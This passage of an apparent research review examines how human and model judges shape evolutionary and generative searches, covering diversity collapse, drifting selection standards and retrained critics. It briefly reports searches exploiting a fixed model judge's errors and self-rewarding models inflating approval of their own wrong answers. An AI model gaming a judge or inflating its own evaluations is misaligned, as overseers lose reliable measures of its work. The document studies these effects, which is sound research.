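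Human selectors' fatigue therefore seems to have partly protected against errors that are rare or hard for the search to reach. Researchers could test this by stopping a model judge after 300 candidates in some runs but not others, then having people rate the winners without knowing which kind of run each came from.

Such ratings are also the simplest defence in ordinary use. If 10% of the winners are exploits, roughly the lower estimate for the grey patterns in Earle and colleagues' archives, a random sample of 20 contains at least one 88% of the time. At 15%, the chance is 96%. A person who can make 400 judgements in a session could check 20 such samples during a run and, on finding an exploit, restart the search from archived pictures that predate it. These checks work when the fault is easy to see, as with fooling images and duplicated limbs. For persuasive but wrong answers, the person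 needs a test to run or a solution to compare, because people misjudge such answers when they only look at them.

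## Why the variety of results shrinks

If a judge slightly favors foxes over fishbones and both pictures are good, choosing the fox is not an error. But after many rounds of such choices, the only pictures left may be of foxes.

### A small preference compounds

Suppose each round of selection multiplies form i's share of the population by e^(rᵢ), where rᵢ measures how much the selector favours that form. The program then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

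xᵢ′ = xᵢe^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼe^(rⱼ).

The rescaling affects every form equally, so it doesn't change the ratio between any two forms. If two forms start out equally common, their ratio after n rounds is e^(n(r₁ − r₂)). If the gap r₁ − r₂ is 0.1, the first round changes their shares from 50% each to 52.5% and 47.5%, a difference too small to notice. The table shows what happens if the gap stays the same.

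| Rounds | Favoured form against one rival | Its share with one rival | Its share with nine equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 7 to 1 | 88% | 45% |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 100 | 22,026 to 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A person who stops at 20 rounds still has about two pictures of the rival form in a batch of 15, and can change their mind and breed from them. With a model judge there is no reason to stop at 20, and by round 50 a batch of 15 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one. Once the last copy is gone, the form can return only if mutation happens to recreate it.

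The ratio depends only on the gap multiplied by the number of rounds. Someone with a gap of 0.25 reaches 148 to 1 in 20 rounds, so stopping early preserves variety only when preferences are weak.

### Strength, taste and supply

At least three things can narrow a search. Selection can be too strong, as when a program breeds only from the top scorer, so the whole next batch descends from one picture. The same taste can apply everywhere, so every line of search moves in the same direction. The generator, the part of the program that produces new candidates, can also have a narrow range, so the selector has little variety to choose from.

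Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. If results still narrow when the program chooses at random, strong preferences can't be the reason. If results stay varied when the same judge selects more parents, selection was too strong. If they stay varied when different judges choose equally strictly, the problem was relying on one judge's taste.

The rebuilt Picbreeder comes close to such a test. Human users and AI agents both picked from sets of 15 pictures made by randomly mutating CPPNs, so the generator can't explain much of the difference between the archives. The remaining possible causes are the agents' shared taste, their instructions, and what the site showed them.

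### Chains with no selector

In many newer systems, a language model also writes the candidates, and this alone can narrow a search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model mutate a short program that steered an agent around a grid. They ran 300 mutations in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. To measure variety, they counted program "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

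They ran 150 of these chains, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. A traditional mutation method, which replaces a random piece of the program with a new random one, produced about 143.

Part of this difference is probably due to the instructions. When asked for "a small mutation", the model averaged 1.7 skeletons, and swapping left for right is a reasonable response to that request. When asked for "exploratory modifications", it averaged 140. Results also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as one skeleton and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 225. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and wording.

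The variety of pictures can shrink in the same way. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew the next picture from that description. The researchers started from 100 sentences chosen to be very different from one another and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, for a total of 700 runs.

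The runs ended in about a dozen kinds of scene, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and cities at night. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended in a luxurious red room. Higher temperatures made each step more variable, but the runs ended in much the same scenes. Runs with four image generators and four describing models also ended in clusters of similar pictures. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how far the text moved at each step, and the image generator for 0.2%.

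The figure of twelve is approximate. It comes from a rule of thumb for choosing the number of clusters, and the same rule gave higher numbers for individual temperatures. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured storms and cathedrals. Hintze and colleagues write about AI systems judging their own work, but no step in the loop compared or rejected candidates. Their experiment is evidence about generation and doesn't show what would happen if a model chose among several pictures in each round.

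### How alike the models are

Using several models could add variety to a search if different models produced different things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model, and report detailed results for 25 models. To compare two responses, they turned each into a vector and measured the cosine similarity.

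Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. This part of the study involved only generating responses, not selecting among them.

Those similarities are less striking than they look, because two responses can score highly just by answering the same question in a similar style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original study's models. Even when two responses to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Still, pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often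 as these pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained.

The river metaphor did recur, however, appearing in 90% of the original responses to the time request and in 80.5% of 750 new ones from 15 more recent models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that most of their paid participants' answers came from language models.

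Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is closer to selection. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from language models, reward models and model judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop would be expected for any judge, because responses of nearly equal quality leave little difference to predict and small errors can change their order. Late in a search, however, most choices are between responses of nearly equal quality.

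### A liking for the typical

The similarity may come partly from the people who helped to train the models. In *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers argue that people who rate answers prefer familiar-sounding text, and that training amplifies this preference. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had found equally correct and modelled each answer's rating as

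r = r_true + α log π(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π(y) is the probability that a model without this training would write it. If raters didn't care how typical an answer was, α would be zero. It came out at 0.57 with one model's probabilities and 0.65 with another's, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

Training then favours answers with high ratings, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. Among equally useful answers, the best solution makes the new probability of each one proportional to

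π(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose one joke was originally twice as likely as another. It becomes four times as likely if α equals β, and 64 times as likely if α is five times β. Repeated selection also turns a slight preference into a large imbalance, but here the raters' choices affected the generator before any search began.

Raters' taste can't be the only cause. The researchers measured the variety of poems from one model at successive stages of training, on a scale with a maximum of 100%. Variety fell from 45.4% to 20.8% when the model learned to imitate example answers, then to 10.8% when it learned from preferences, so about 70% of the fall came before preference training. Later training can also have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

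Model judges may share the raters' preference for typical text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges' preferences depended on their model family, and linked much of this difference to the probability each judge assigned to the text. If model judges do prefer typical text, using the same model to write and to judge could narrow a search at both stages, because the judge would favour what the writer was already most likely to produce.

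### One average or many lines

A crowd with varied tastes doesn't preserve variety if the program combines the users' votes into one score. Suppose half the users rate round shapes 10 and angular shapes 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone rates a bland compromise 6. The round and angular shapes each average 5, so the program selects the compromise every time, although it is nobody's favourite.

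When no option suits both groups of users, averaging their preferences only slows the narrowing. If 60% of users favour round shapes by 0.1 and 40% favour angular ones by 0.1, the average gap is 0.02 in favour of round shapes. The ratio of round to angular shapes then reaches 148 to 1 after 250 rounds instead of 50, leaving almost no angular shapes for the 40% of users who prefer them.

With separate lines, a user who likes angular shapes can branch from an angular picture even when angular pictures have become rare, as long as the site still shows one. If such users run 40% of sessions, about 40% of new pictures will be angular, and this share doesn't shrink from round to round. Each line may still narrow, but different lines narrow towards different users' tastes.

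Picbreeder had no single objective for everyone, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* credits the site's continued variety to this. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) adds that long lines of descent usually passed through many users with different strategies and motives. It also suggests that users were unlikely to publish a picture that added nothing interesting to its parent, which would have discouraged near-copies.

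### An archive that deletes nothing

Picbreeder's archive also protected variety by keeping old pictures. Suppose an archive starts with 100 round pictures and 100 angular ones, and every new picture branches from an existing one of the same form. Any picture can be a parent, but each round one is e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely to be chosen as each angular one. By the time the archive holds 10,000 pictures, round ones outnumber angular ones by only about 1.5 to 1. The old pictures remain available as parents, so the preference has much less effect than in a population that the program replaces every generation.

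This protection depends on users being able to find the old pictures. If everyone branches from a short list of favourites, the rest of the archive has no influence on new pictures. Suppose an archive has ten forms, including foxes, with 100 pictures each, and the next 9,000 pictures all descend from foxes. The archive still contains every form, but 91% of it is now foxes and each other form makes up 1%. A random sample of 20 pictures then has only an 18% chance of including a given rare form.

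The lists of popular pictures on the rebuilt Picbreeder may have hidden rarer forms in this way. Earle and colleagues' agents were also less likely than people to start from a fresh random population, the only option on the site that doesn't depend on the archive. Showing more random or rarely used pictures would be an easy remedy, though agents might ignore them.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to divide the search into niches, as MAP-Elites does. *EvoPref* (2026) argues from a simplified model that a search with a grid of niches should collect a growing number of distinct solutions, whereas a single optimisation run tends to end with one. In practice, the choice of features that define the niches matters a great deal. *LEVI* (2026) describes a search for scheduling programs on two problems and measures variety as the average distance between the programs in the final archive.

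| Version of the search | Variety, first problem | Variety, second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker features for the niches | 0.054 | 0.068 |
| No varied set of starting programs | 0.090 | 0.146 |

The full method fell between these two. The version with the most variety had filled many of its niches with low-scoring programs, so its extra variety came with lower quality. Niches can also separate candidates that differ only on the surface. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) points out that most such searches keep no record of the principles behind their solutions, so an archive of different-looking programs may repeat one idea many times.

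Rewarding novelty can favor noise. For example, a search might reward black-and-white pictures of 128 × 128 pixels for differing from earlier ones. Two pictures of random static differ in about half of their 16,384 pixels, give or take 64, so each new one is about as novel as the last, and the search can keep generating them indefinitely. A second good picture of a fox is much harder to make and receives a smaller reward, because it resembles the first.

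Measuring novelty with a vision-language model helps only if the model treats all static as alike. The grey patterns on the rebuilt Picbreeder give reason to doubt that it does. Agents asked for novelty there also published many abstract or finely patterned pictures. Requiring a minimum quality before rewarding novelty would exclude static, but somebody would have to judge quality, which brings back that judge's taste.

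Random choices weaken the preference without removing it. If a quarter of choices are random, a gap of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.075, and the favoured form takes 67 rounds instead of 50 to reach a ratio of 148 to 1. Random choices also let bad candidates through, which probably explains why the pictures on the rebuilt Picbreeder became less sharp. The program has to make the random choices itself instead of asking the model to. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick evenly among options gave the same one in over 94% of calls.

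*Verbalized Sampling* gets round this problem by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities. In a test with human raters, jokes written this way scored 3.01 for variety on a scale of 1 to 4, compared with 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time. But jokes requested five at once, without probabilities, scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little. They added more for poems, which scored 2.39 compared with 2.07 for a plain list. The method somewhat lowered the writing's quality, as rated by another model, though less with larger models. A selector could work similarly by giving each of 15 pictures a probability and having the program pick one at random using those probabilities.

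Using different models as judges brings less variety than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, so people's errors overlap too, but less. Running nine judges costs roughly nine times as much as running one, and the panel was no better, or only trivially better, than its best member.

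These questions had right answers, and models might differ more in their tastes than in their mistakes. Even so, a majority vote averages the judges' preferences, so a search for variety would do better to let each judge guide a separate line of search. *DEI* (2026) similarly argues for generating candidates with different models, because each model produces its own range of candidates.

Prompting one model to take on different personalities is cheaper than adding models, but probably adds less variety of judgment. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judges, some of which used the same model family with a different set-up. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt added less than changing the model family. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. However, the judges were labelling products, a task in which personality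 can make little difference.

Giving a model a personality can have a larger effect in creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. The number of independent directions in which the responses varied, measured from their vectors, rose from 44 to 120. But when another model sorted the responses by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea did become less dominant, though the labelling model could not classify many of the poet's responses. A personality may therefore change a model's style far more than the ideas it produces. This is a reason to be cautious about the high coverage that 1,000 personalities achieved on Picbreeder.

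### Refinement, and crowds that converge

Variety also shrinks when people pass things on to one another. In experiments going back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in 1932, one person retells a story or redraws a picture from memory, and each person after that works from the previous version. Hintze and colleagues note that such chains drift towards what the participants already expect. When people pass on a mathematical relationship, for example, the chain tends to end with a rising straight line, whatever it started with. Hintze and colleagues say that variety collapses more completely in their image loops, but they ran no human chains for comparison. They add that people who can respond to each other keep more variety than people who only pass things on. Picbreeder's users could do something similar by leaving a popular line of images and starting elsewhere.

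Narrowing can also be a good sign. A breeder who has found a promising skull should make many skulls, because most improvements are small and finding them takes many attempts. DarwinTunes kept one shared population, and its music improved for hundreds of generations before levelling off. If an archive contained one excellent fox and 50 rough drafts of it, deleting the drafts would make the archive look more varied without improving the search.

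A search is still refining its results if the later versions are improving. To test this, researchers could take early and late foxes from the same archive and ask people which they prefer, without revealing the order. If people consistently choose the later ones, the repetition is at least improving quality. If they can't tell which are better and the agents are still publishing foxes, the search is repeating foxes without improving them.

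## How the standard of selection changes during a search

Asking people whether late foxes are better than early ones works only if they judge both by the same standard. Someone who has bred foxes for a month may have come to like exactly the kind of foxes they bred. A person's standard can shift quite a bit during a long search, and the cause of the shift matters.

### Aims that follow the finds

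People often change their aims because of what they have just seen. Woolley and Stanley report that setting out to breed a particular kind of picture on Picbreeder, such as a flower or a butterfly, proved futile, while beginners with no expectations frequently found appealing pictures within 10 to 30 generations. Their paper gives no counts for either group.

Stanley told the University of Central Florida in 2015 that none of his theory would exist if he had not bred the car, because finding it contradicted what his education had taught him about achievement. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to science funding and schools, and hold that mechanical metrics cannot capture great achievement. They see a shifting aim as a strength because an aim fixed at the start can reflect only what people knew then. For example, a user who had insisted on aliens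 would have rejected the first face whose eyes were turning into wheels.

A selector can change aims without changing standards. Stanley gave up aliens for a car, but he may have wanted striking, recognisable pictures all along. On Picbreeder, a line of pictures could also change direction without anyone changing their mind, because the next user had different tastes. Later users of a line still inherited features that earlier users had favoured, such as left-right symmetry, whatever they were looking for.

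Evaluators' criteria also change in more practical work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who were setting up automatic checks on the output of language models. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading, which the paper calls criteria drift. This suggests that a judge tuned to match someone's first fifty grades may be matching a standard the person has since revised.

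### What a frozen judge gives up

Many model judges are frozen, meaning that their weights don't change during a search. CLIP, for example, gives a picture the same score at the end of a search as at the start. This makes results easy to compare, but it also means that the judge doesn't score a picture of a fox any lower after seeing many similar ones.

A fixed judge also can't respond to cheating. Peter Todd makes this point about programs that compose music in his chapter in Wallin, Merker and Brown's *The Origins of Music* (2000). Dull solutions could trick automatic critics, and the population then converged on those solutions. Human critics could escape by changing what they were listening for. Keeping a judge fixed therefore prevents one problem but makes cheating worse, since the search has unlimited time to find the judge's errors.

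Frozen weights don't guarantee a fixed standard either. A model that reads its own earlier choices may start to conform to them, as Earle and colleagues suspect happened with the agents that kept breeding soda cans. In ASAL++, a second model rewrites the target every round. Researchers can also retrain a judge on what it selected, or the company that runs it can replace it with a new version. An archive begun under Gemini 2.5 Pro and continued under the preview of Gemini 3 Pro might have drifted towards mushrooms without anyone intending it. Researchers can compare choices before and after a version change if they know its date, but drift through retraining or a growing history is gradual and easier to miss.

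### Critics with nobody to please

Todd and Gregory Werner's 1997 simulation of evolving courtship songs is a clear example of a drifting standard. Each male had a song of 32 notes, chosen from 24 pitches. Each female had a table of how likely she expected each pitch to be followed by each other pitch. She listened to a few males picked at random, mated with the one she rated highest and had one child, which inherited a mixture of both parents' songs and preferences. Miranda and Todd add in *Computational Evolutionary Musicology* (2007) that the program then removed a third of the population at random.

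The most productive of the three rating rules rewarded surprise. For every step from pitch a to pitch b, it added

max over k of p(k | a) − p(b | a),

where p(k | a) is the probability that the female gave to pitch k after pitch a. If she expected a G after a C 75% of the time and an E 15% of the time, then moving from C to E added 0.60 and moving from C to G added nothing. A random song would not do especially well, because a song has to raise a strong expectation before it can break one.

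The first females' tables came from simple folk tunes, so the standard at first somewhat resembled human taste. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 1,000 generations. In some runs the tables evolved, and in others each daughter inherited an exact copy of her mother's table. With the surprise rule and two males per female, most songs ended up about 18 notes away from the population's most common song when the tables evolved, compared with 11 when they did not. The songs also kept changing faster over time.

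The evolving critics did better on variety and continued change, but nobody could say whether the songs were any good. Todd writes that once evolution began, the population's taste would quickly lose any hope of matching human taste. The researchers could not judge progress by listening, so they counted differing notes. In a later passage that Machado and colleagues quote, Todd and Werner wrote that one of the biggest problems with their approach was that, without human influence on its critics, the system "can rapidly evolve its own unconstrained aesthetics".

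This is unsurprising given the rules of the simulation. Every female had exactly one child regardless of her preferences, so a preference that stayed close to folk music had no reproductive advantage. A preference could spread only by chance, or because the males who carried it also happened to sing songs that other females already liked.

A moving standard did not guarantee variety. When females chose among 20 males instead of two, most songs differed from the most common one by only one or two notes. In one such run, with evolving tables and the surprise rule, the population split for about 200 generations into two groups, each with its own narrow style. The number of males each female heard also had a larger effect on the speed of change than whether the tables evolved.

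### Three thousand paintings as an anchor

Machado and colleagues' method of breeding pictures that a network mistakes for paintings, published in 2008, lets the judge change but holds part of its training data fixed. The full loop has seven steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of outside pictures. They used 3,322 works by 14 artists, including Monet, Klee and Picasso.
2. The breeding program makes a set of random pictures, in this case 3,500.
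3. A neural network learns to tell the two sets apart.
4. The program breeds new pictures, and scores each one by how strongly the network takes it for an outside picture.
5. The run stops at a set limit, here 50 generations of 50 pictures.
6. The run's 2,500 pictures join the program's own set.
7. The process returns to step 3.

The network that guided the search never saw the pictures themselves. It received 41 measurements of each one, such as how well its colours and brightness compress. It returned one number for how much the picture belonged with the paintings, O₁, and another for how much it belonged with the program's work, O₂. The score was

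10 × ((1 + O₁ − O₂) / 2)²,

and anything above 4.9 counted as a painting.

The researchers ran the search eleven times, retraining the judge after each round. Every round began from the same random population, whose best picture scored 0.55 with the first judge and 0.01 with the eleventh. The search passed a score of 4.9 at generation 4 in the first round, but not until generation 16 in the eleventh. The style also changed, with the eleventh round settling on a few hues with little saturation. Since the starting pictures were identical, the change of judge probably explains most of the difference.

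Both rounds nevertheless ended with scores close to 10. Each judge marked its own round, so the scores can't show whether the later pictures looked more like paintings. Machado and colleagues use a two-measurement example to explain why they might not. Suppose paintings cluster around the point (4, 3) and the program's pictures around (6, 4). A judge could separate them by accepting everything whose first measurement is 5.5 or less. It would then accept a picture at (0, 10), which is more than three times as far from the paintings as the program's old pictures were.

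The next judge learns to reject such pictures, so the search has to find different ones. Machado and colleagues conclude that the loop must eventually approach the paintings, though erratically, if the search and the judge can always succeed at their tasks. That condition is hard to meet, because pictures described by 41 measurements can differ from both sets in a great many ways, and each round rules out only those that the search has just found.

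The anchor also needs enough influence on training. By the twelfth round, the paintings made up only about 10% of the pictures, and the rest were the program's own work. The researchers repeated the paintings during training so that both sets kept equal influence.

To see how the judge had changed, they tested the first and eleventh networks on three sets of pictures that neither had trained on. The table shows how often each network accepted a picture as a painting.

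| Test pictures | First judge | Eleventh judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by other artists | 99.68% | 96.88% |
| 947 paintings from a web image search | 96.41% | 90.92% |
| 278 favourites that students had bred with the program | 17.99% | 10.07% |

Machado and colleagues interpreted this as the judge becoming better at identifying the program's images while still recognising paintings. That is fair but incomplete, because the judge had become stricter about everything. It rejected about 3% of the masterpieces, up from 0.3%, and 9% of the web paintings, up from under 4%. It also rejected nine in ten of the students' favourites. A program had drawn those pictures, so rejecting them was correct for the task the researchers had set, but it shows that this task is different from judging whether people like a picture.

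The anchor also tied the network to a rather conventional idea of a painting. In a further test that made the network more likely to reject outside pictures, its most frequent mistakes included a Modigliani sculpture, a Modigliani pencil drawing and a stereoscopic work by Dalí. All were unusual among the 3,322. Whoever assembles an anchor decides, perhaps unintentionally, what counts as normal.

This single experiment shows that a fixed set can preserve a changing judge's ability to recognise that set. No independent people rated the bred pictures, so it remains uncertain whether the search also stayed close to human taste.

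### Judges that forget

About a decade later, Soderlund and Blair used a similar loop in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning* to test how much a retrained judge should retain from earlier rounds. Their fixed set of real examples was 50,000 images of handwritten digits. In each round, the system evolved a short program to draw one picture that the judge would classify as a real digit. The system then added that picture to the set of fakes and retrained the judge.

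Each judge trained either on the fakes from every earlier round or only on those from the last ten, and either kept its weights between rounds or started again from random weights. The researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times for 500 rounds, then had all 40 final judges rate all 20,000 pictures.

The table gives the average ratings for the last 200 pictures of each run, excluding ratings by that run's own judge. A rating of 0 means the judge took the picture for a real digit, and 100 means it was certain the picture was fake.

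| Final judge | Pictures from runs with: restarted judge, last ten rounds | Kept weights, last ten rounds | Kept weights, all rounds | Restarted judge, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted, last ten rounds | 45.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Kept weights, last ten rounds | 97.8 | 56.1 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| Kept weights, all rounds | 99.9 | 83.3 | 63.9 | 60.0 |
| Restarted, all rounds | 99.3 | 84.6 | 75.1 | 62.4 |

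The judges with the least memory accepted almost any picture from the other runs, and pictures bred to fool them hardly ever fooled a judge with a full memory. Without the cross-ratings, the runs with these judges would have looked just as successful as the others, because in every run the program kept breeding until the current judge's rating fell below 1.

Keeping a judge's weights from one round to the next preserved some memory of pictures that had left the training set. But among judges that trained on every round, those that restarted from scratch each time worked slightly better. Soderlund and Blair suggest either that restarting made successive judges more varied, or that the judges that kept their weights had trained for too long on the crude early pictures.

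These results favour keeping old failures as well as old successes. A judge that retrains only on recent winners can lose the ability to reject a trick from fifty rounds ago, which the search can then use again. The experiment measured only how well judges could spot fakes, though the researchers had the impression that the pictures with the lowest ratings tended to look most like digits.

### Models that learn from their own choices

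Newer systems raise the same problem in a different form, because one model may write the candidates, judge them and train on the winners. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simpler case, in which a generator repeatedly retrains on whichever of its outputs a selector picks. When the selector chooses from many outputs at a time, even a slight preference compounds from round to round. The paper proves that the selector's average liking for the outputs rises towards its maximum, and that mixing in real data every round can keep the process stable.

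In their proof, the generator changes but the selector's preferences do not. If the same model generates and judges, retraining may change its preferences too, because a model may come to prefer what it has seen most often. Suppose that two forms start out equally common, and that the judge's preference for the first is 0.1 plus a tenth of the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. Each round adds this preference to that logarithm. After 20 rounds, the preference has grown from 0.1 to 0.67, and the first form outnumbers the second by about 307 to 1. If the preference had stayed at 0.1, the ratio would be only about 7 to 1.

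An anchor, meaning a fixed set of examples in the judge's training data, limits this growth. If the anchor makes up half of the data and is split evenly between the two forms, the full mixture is never more lopsided than three to one, and the judge's preference can't rise above 0.21. The archive still narrows, because even the original preference of 0.1 would eventually narrow it.

Real models don't always get worse at judging when they train on their own verdicts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 write answers, score them and train on its preferences for several rounds. Its agreement with human rankings improved slightly, but its answers more than doubled in length, which could reflect either a real improvement or a growing bias toward length. But in Zhou's experiments, training raised the models' approval of their own answers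 while most of those answers stayed wrong. The two results are compatible because a model can get better at ranking ordinary answers while training pushes it toward the particular answers it misjudges.

Written standards can drift as well. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models, each of which rewrote the previous version. They found that properties such as length, difficulty and toxicity tended to move towards particular values, more strongly when the instructions were open-ended than when they were tightly constrained. Their chains had no selector, but a judge that rewrites its own criteria after each round forms the same kind of chain, and an instruction such as "keep whatever is interesting" allows considerable drift. A sensible precaution would be to keep the original wording visible to the model and let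 it only add notes.

None of these experiments tracked a model's taste during a long open-ended search while people re-rated the results. They show that each mechanism can change a standard, but provide little evidence of how much the mechanisms would change one together.

### Discovery or loss of control

Researchers disagree about whether such movement is welcome. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between control and creativity, since constraints that make a search predictable may also remove the surprises that justify running it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) puts more weight on control, arguing that systems which keep generating new behaviour and building on it are hard to predict and to keep aligned with what people want.

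Much of the disagreement is about whether later approval can justify a change of standard. Stanley's car is the best evidence that it can. The car failed by his original aim, and he was right to change the aim. But later approval is weak evidence when the approver's taste has shifted gradually during the search, because that person may approve of the result even if it is worse.

The car passes a harder test, because people who never saw the alien can recognise it as a car. There is no such evidence for Todd and Werner's songs, since only the critics that evolved with them had any reason to prefer them. A useful test of any change is therefore whether it appeals to people outside the process that produced it.

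Outsiders shouldn't be the only judges, however, because some good work takes time to appreciate. Romero, Machado and colleagues, in *On the Development of Critics in Evolutionary Computation Artists* (2003), argue that people can assess the value of an artwork only in its cultural context. They want artificial critics to keep adapting, but within a mixed society of people and programs. In their plan, a critic first takes tests with clear answers, such as naming the artist of a work, and then more subjective ones. The society considers each member's opinion instead of averaging them, and people can join or leave as it develops. The plan allows the standard to drift as long as people help cause the drift. The paper mostly describes a plan rather than results, and a few people among many fast programs might have little influence.

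How much drift to allow also depends on what the search produces. If people dislike where an archive of pictures has drifted, they can return to an earlier branch. A search that produces agents able to act in the world may do harm before anyone compares its old and new winners. Approval afterwards seems enough for pictures, but with such agents, people should approve a new judge, or new instructions for the old one, before it selects anything that others will use. The search could still change its aims freely in the meantime.

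### Measuring drift

The results of a search can change even when the standard of selection doesn't. In one version of Todd and Werner's simulation, the males' songs changed quickly in the first few generations although the females' preferences stayed fixed, because the males were catching up with what the females liked. To measure a change in the standard, researchers have to hold the candidates fixed and compare the judges' choices at different points in the search.

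This requires saving the original judge, including its weights or version, its instructions and any history it was given. Because a company may withdraw a model, recording the judge's choices on a fixed set of pairs at the start is also useful. Later, researchers can pair early winners with late ones and show each pair to the saved judge, the current judge and a panel of people who don't know which picture is older. Pairs are better than scores, because people's scores depend on what else they have just seen.

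| Saved judge prefers | Current judge prefers | People prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | Late | The results improved by a standard that held still |
| Early | Late | Late | The standard moved, and people approve |
| Early | Late | Early | The standard moved away from people |
| Late | Late | Early | The search exploited an error that both judges share |

Machado and colleagues compared old and new judges on a fixed set of pictures, and Soderlund and Blair had many judges rate the same pictures. Neither team had a human panel, so they could show that one judge was stricter than another but could not distinguish between the cases in the second and third rows of this table.

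A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a moderate shift. Suppose the saved judge picks the darker of two drawings in 50% of 400 pairs and the current judge picks it in 60%. If the two sets of choices are independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers should first give the saved judge the same pairs twice, since a language model's choices may vary even when it has not drifted.

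The panel needs checking too, because people's criteria change as they grade. Repeating some of the first pairs at the end of a session would show how far the panel's standard had moved. Including both newcomers and people who had followed the search would help to distinguish an acquired taste from a mistake. If the followers like the late pictures and the newcomers don't, researchers could show the newcomers more of the archive and ask them again. If the newcomers then like the late pictures, they may have acquired a taste worth having, or the pictures may just have become familiar. To test this, a second group could spend the same time with an equally unfamiliar archive bred by random choice. If their liking for those pictures increased just as much, familiarity would be the better explanation.
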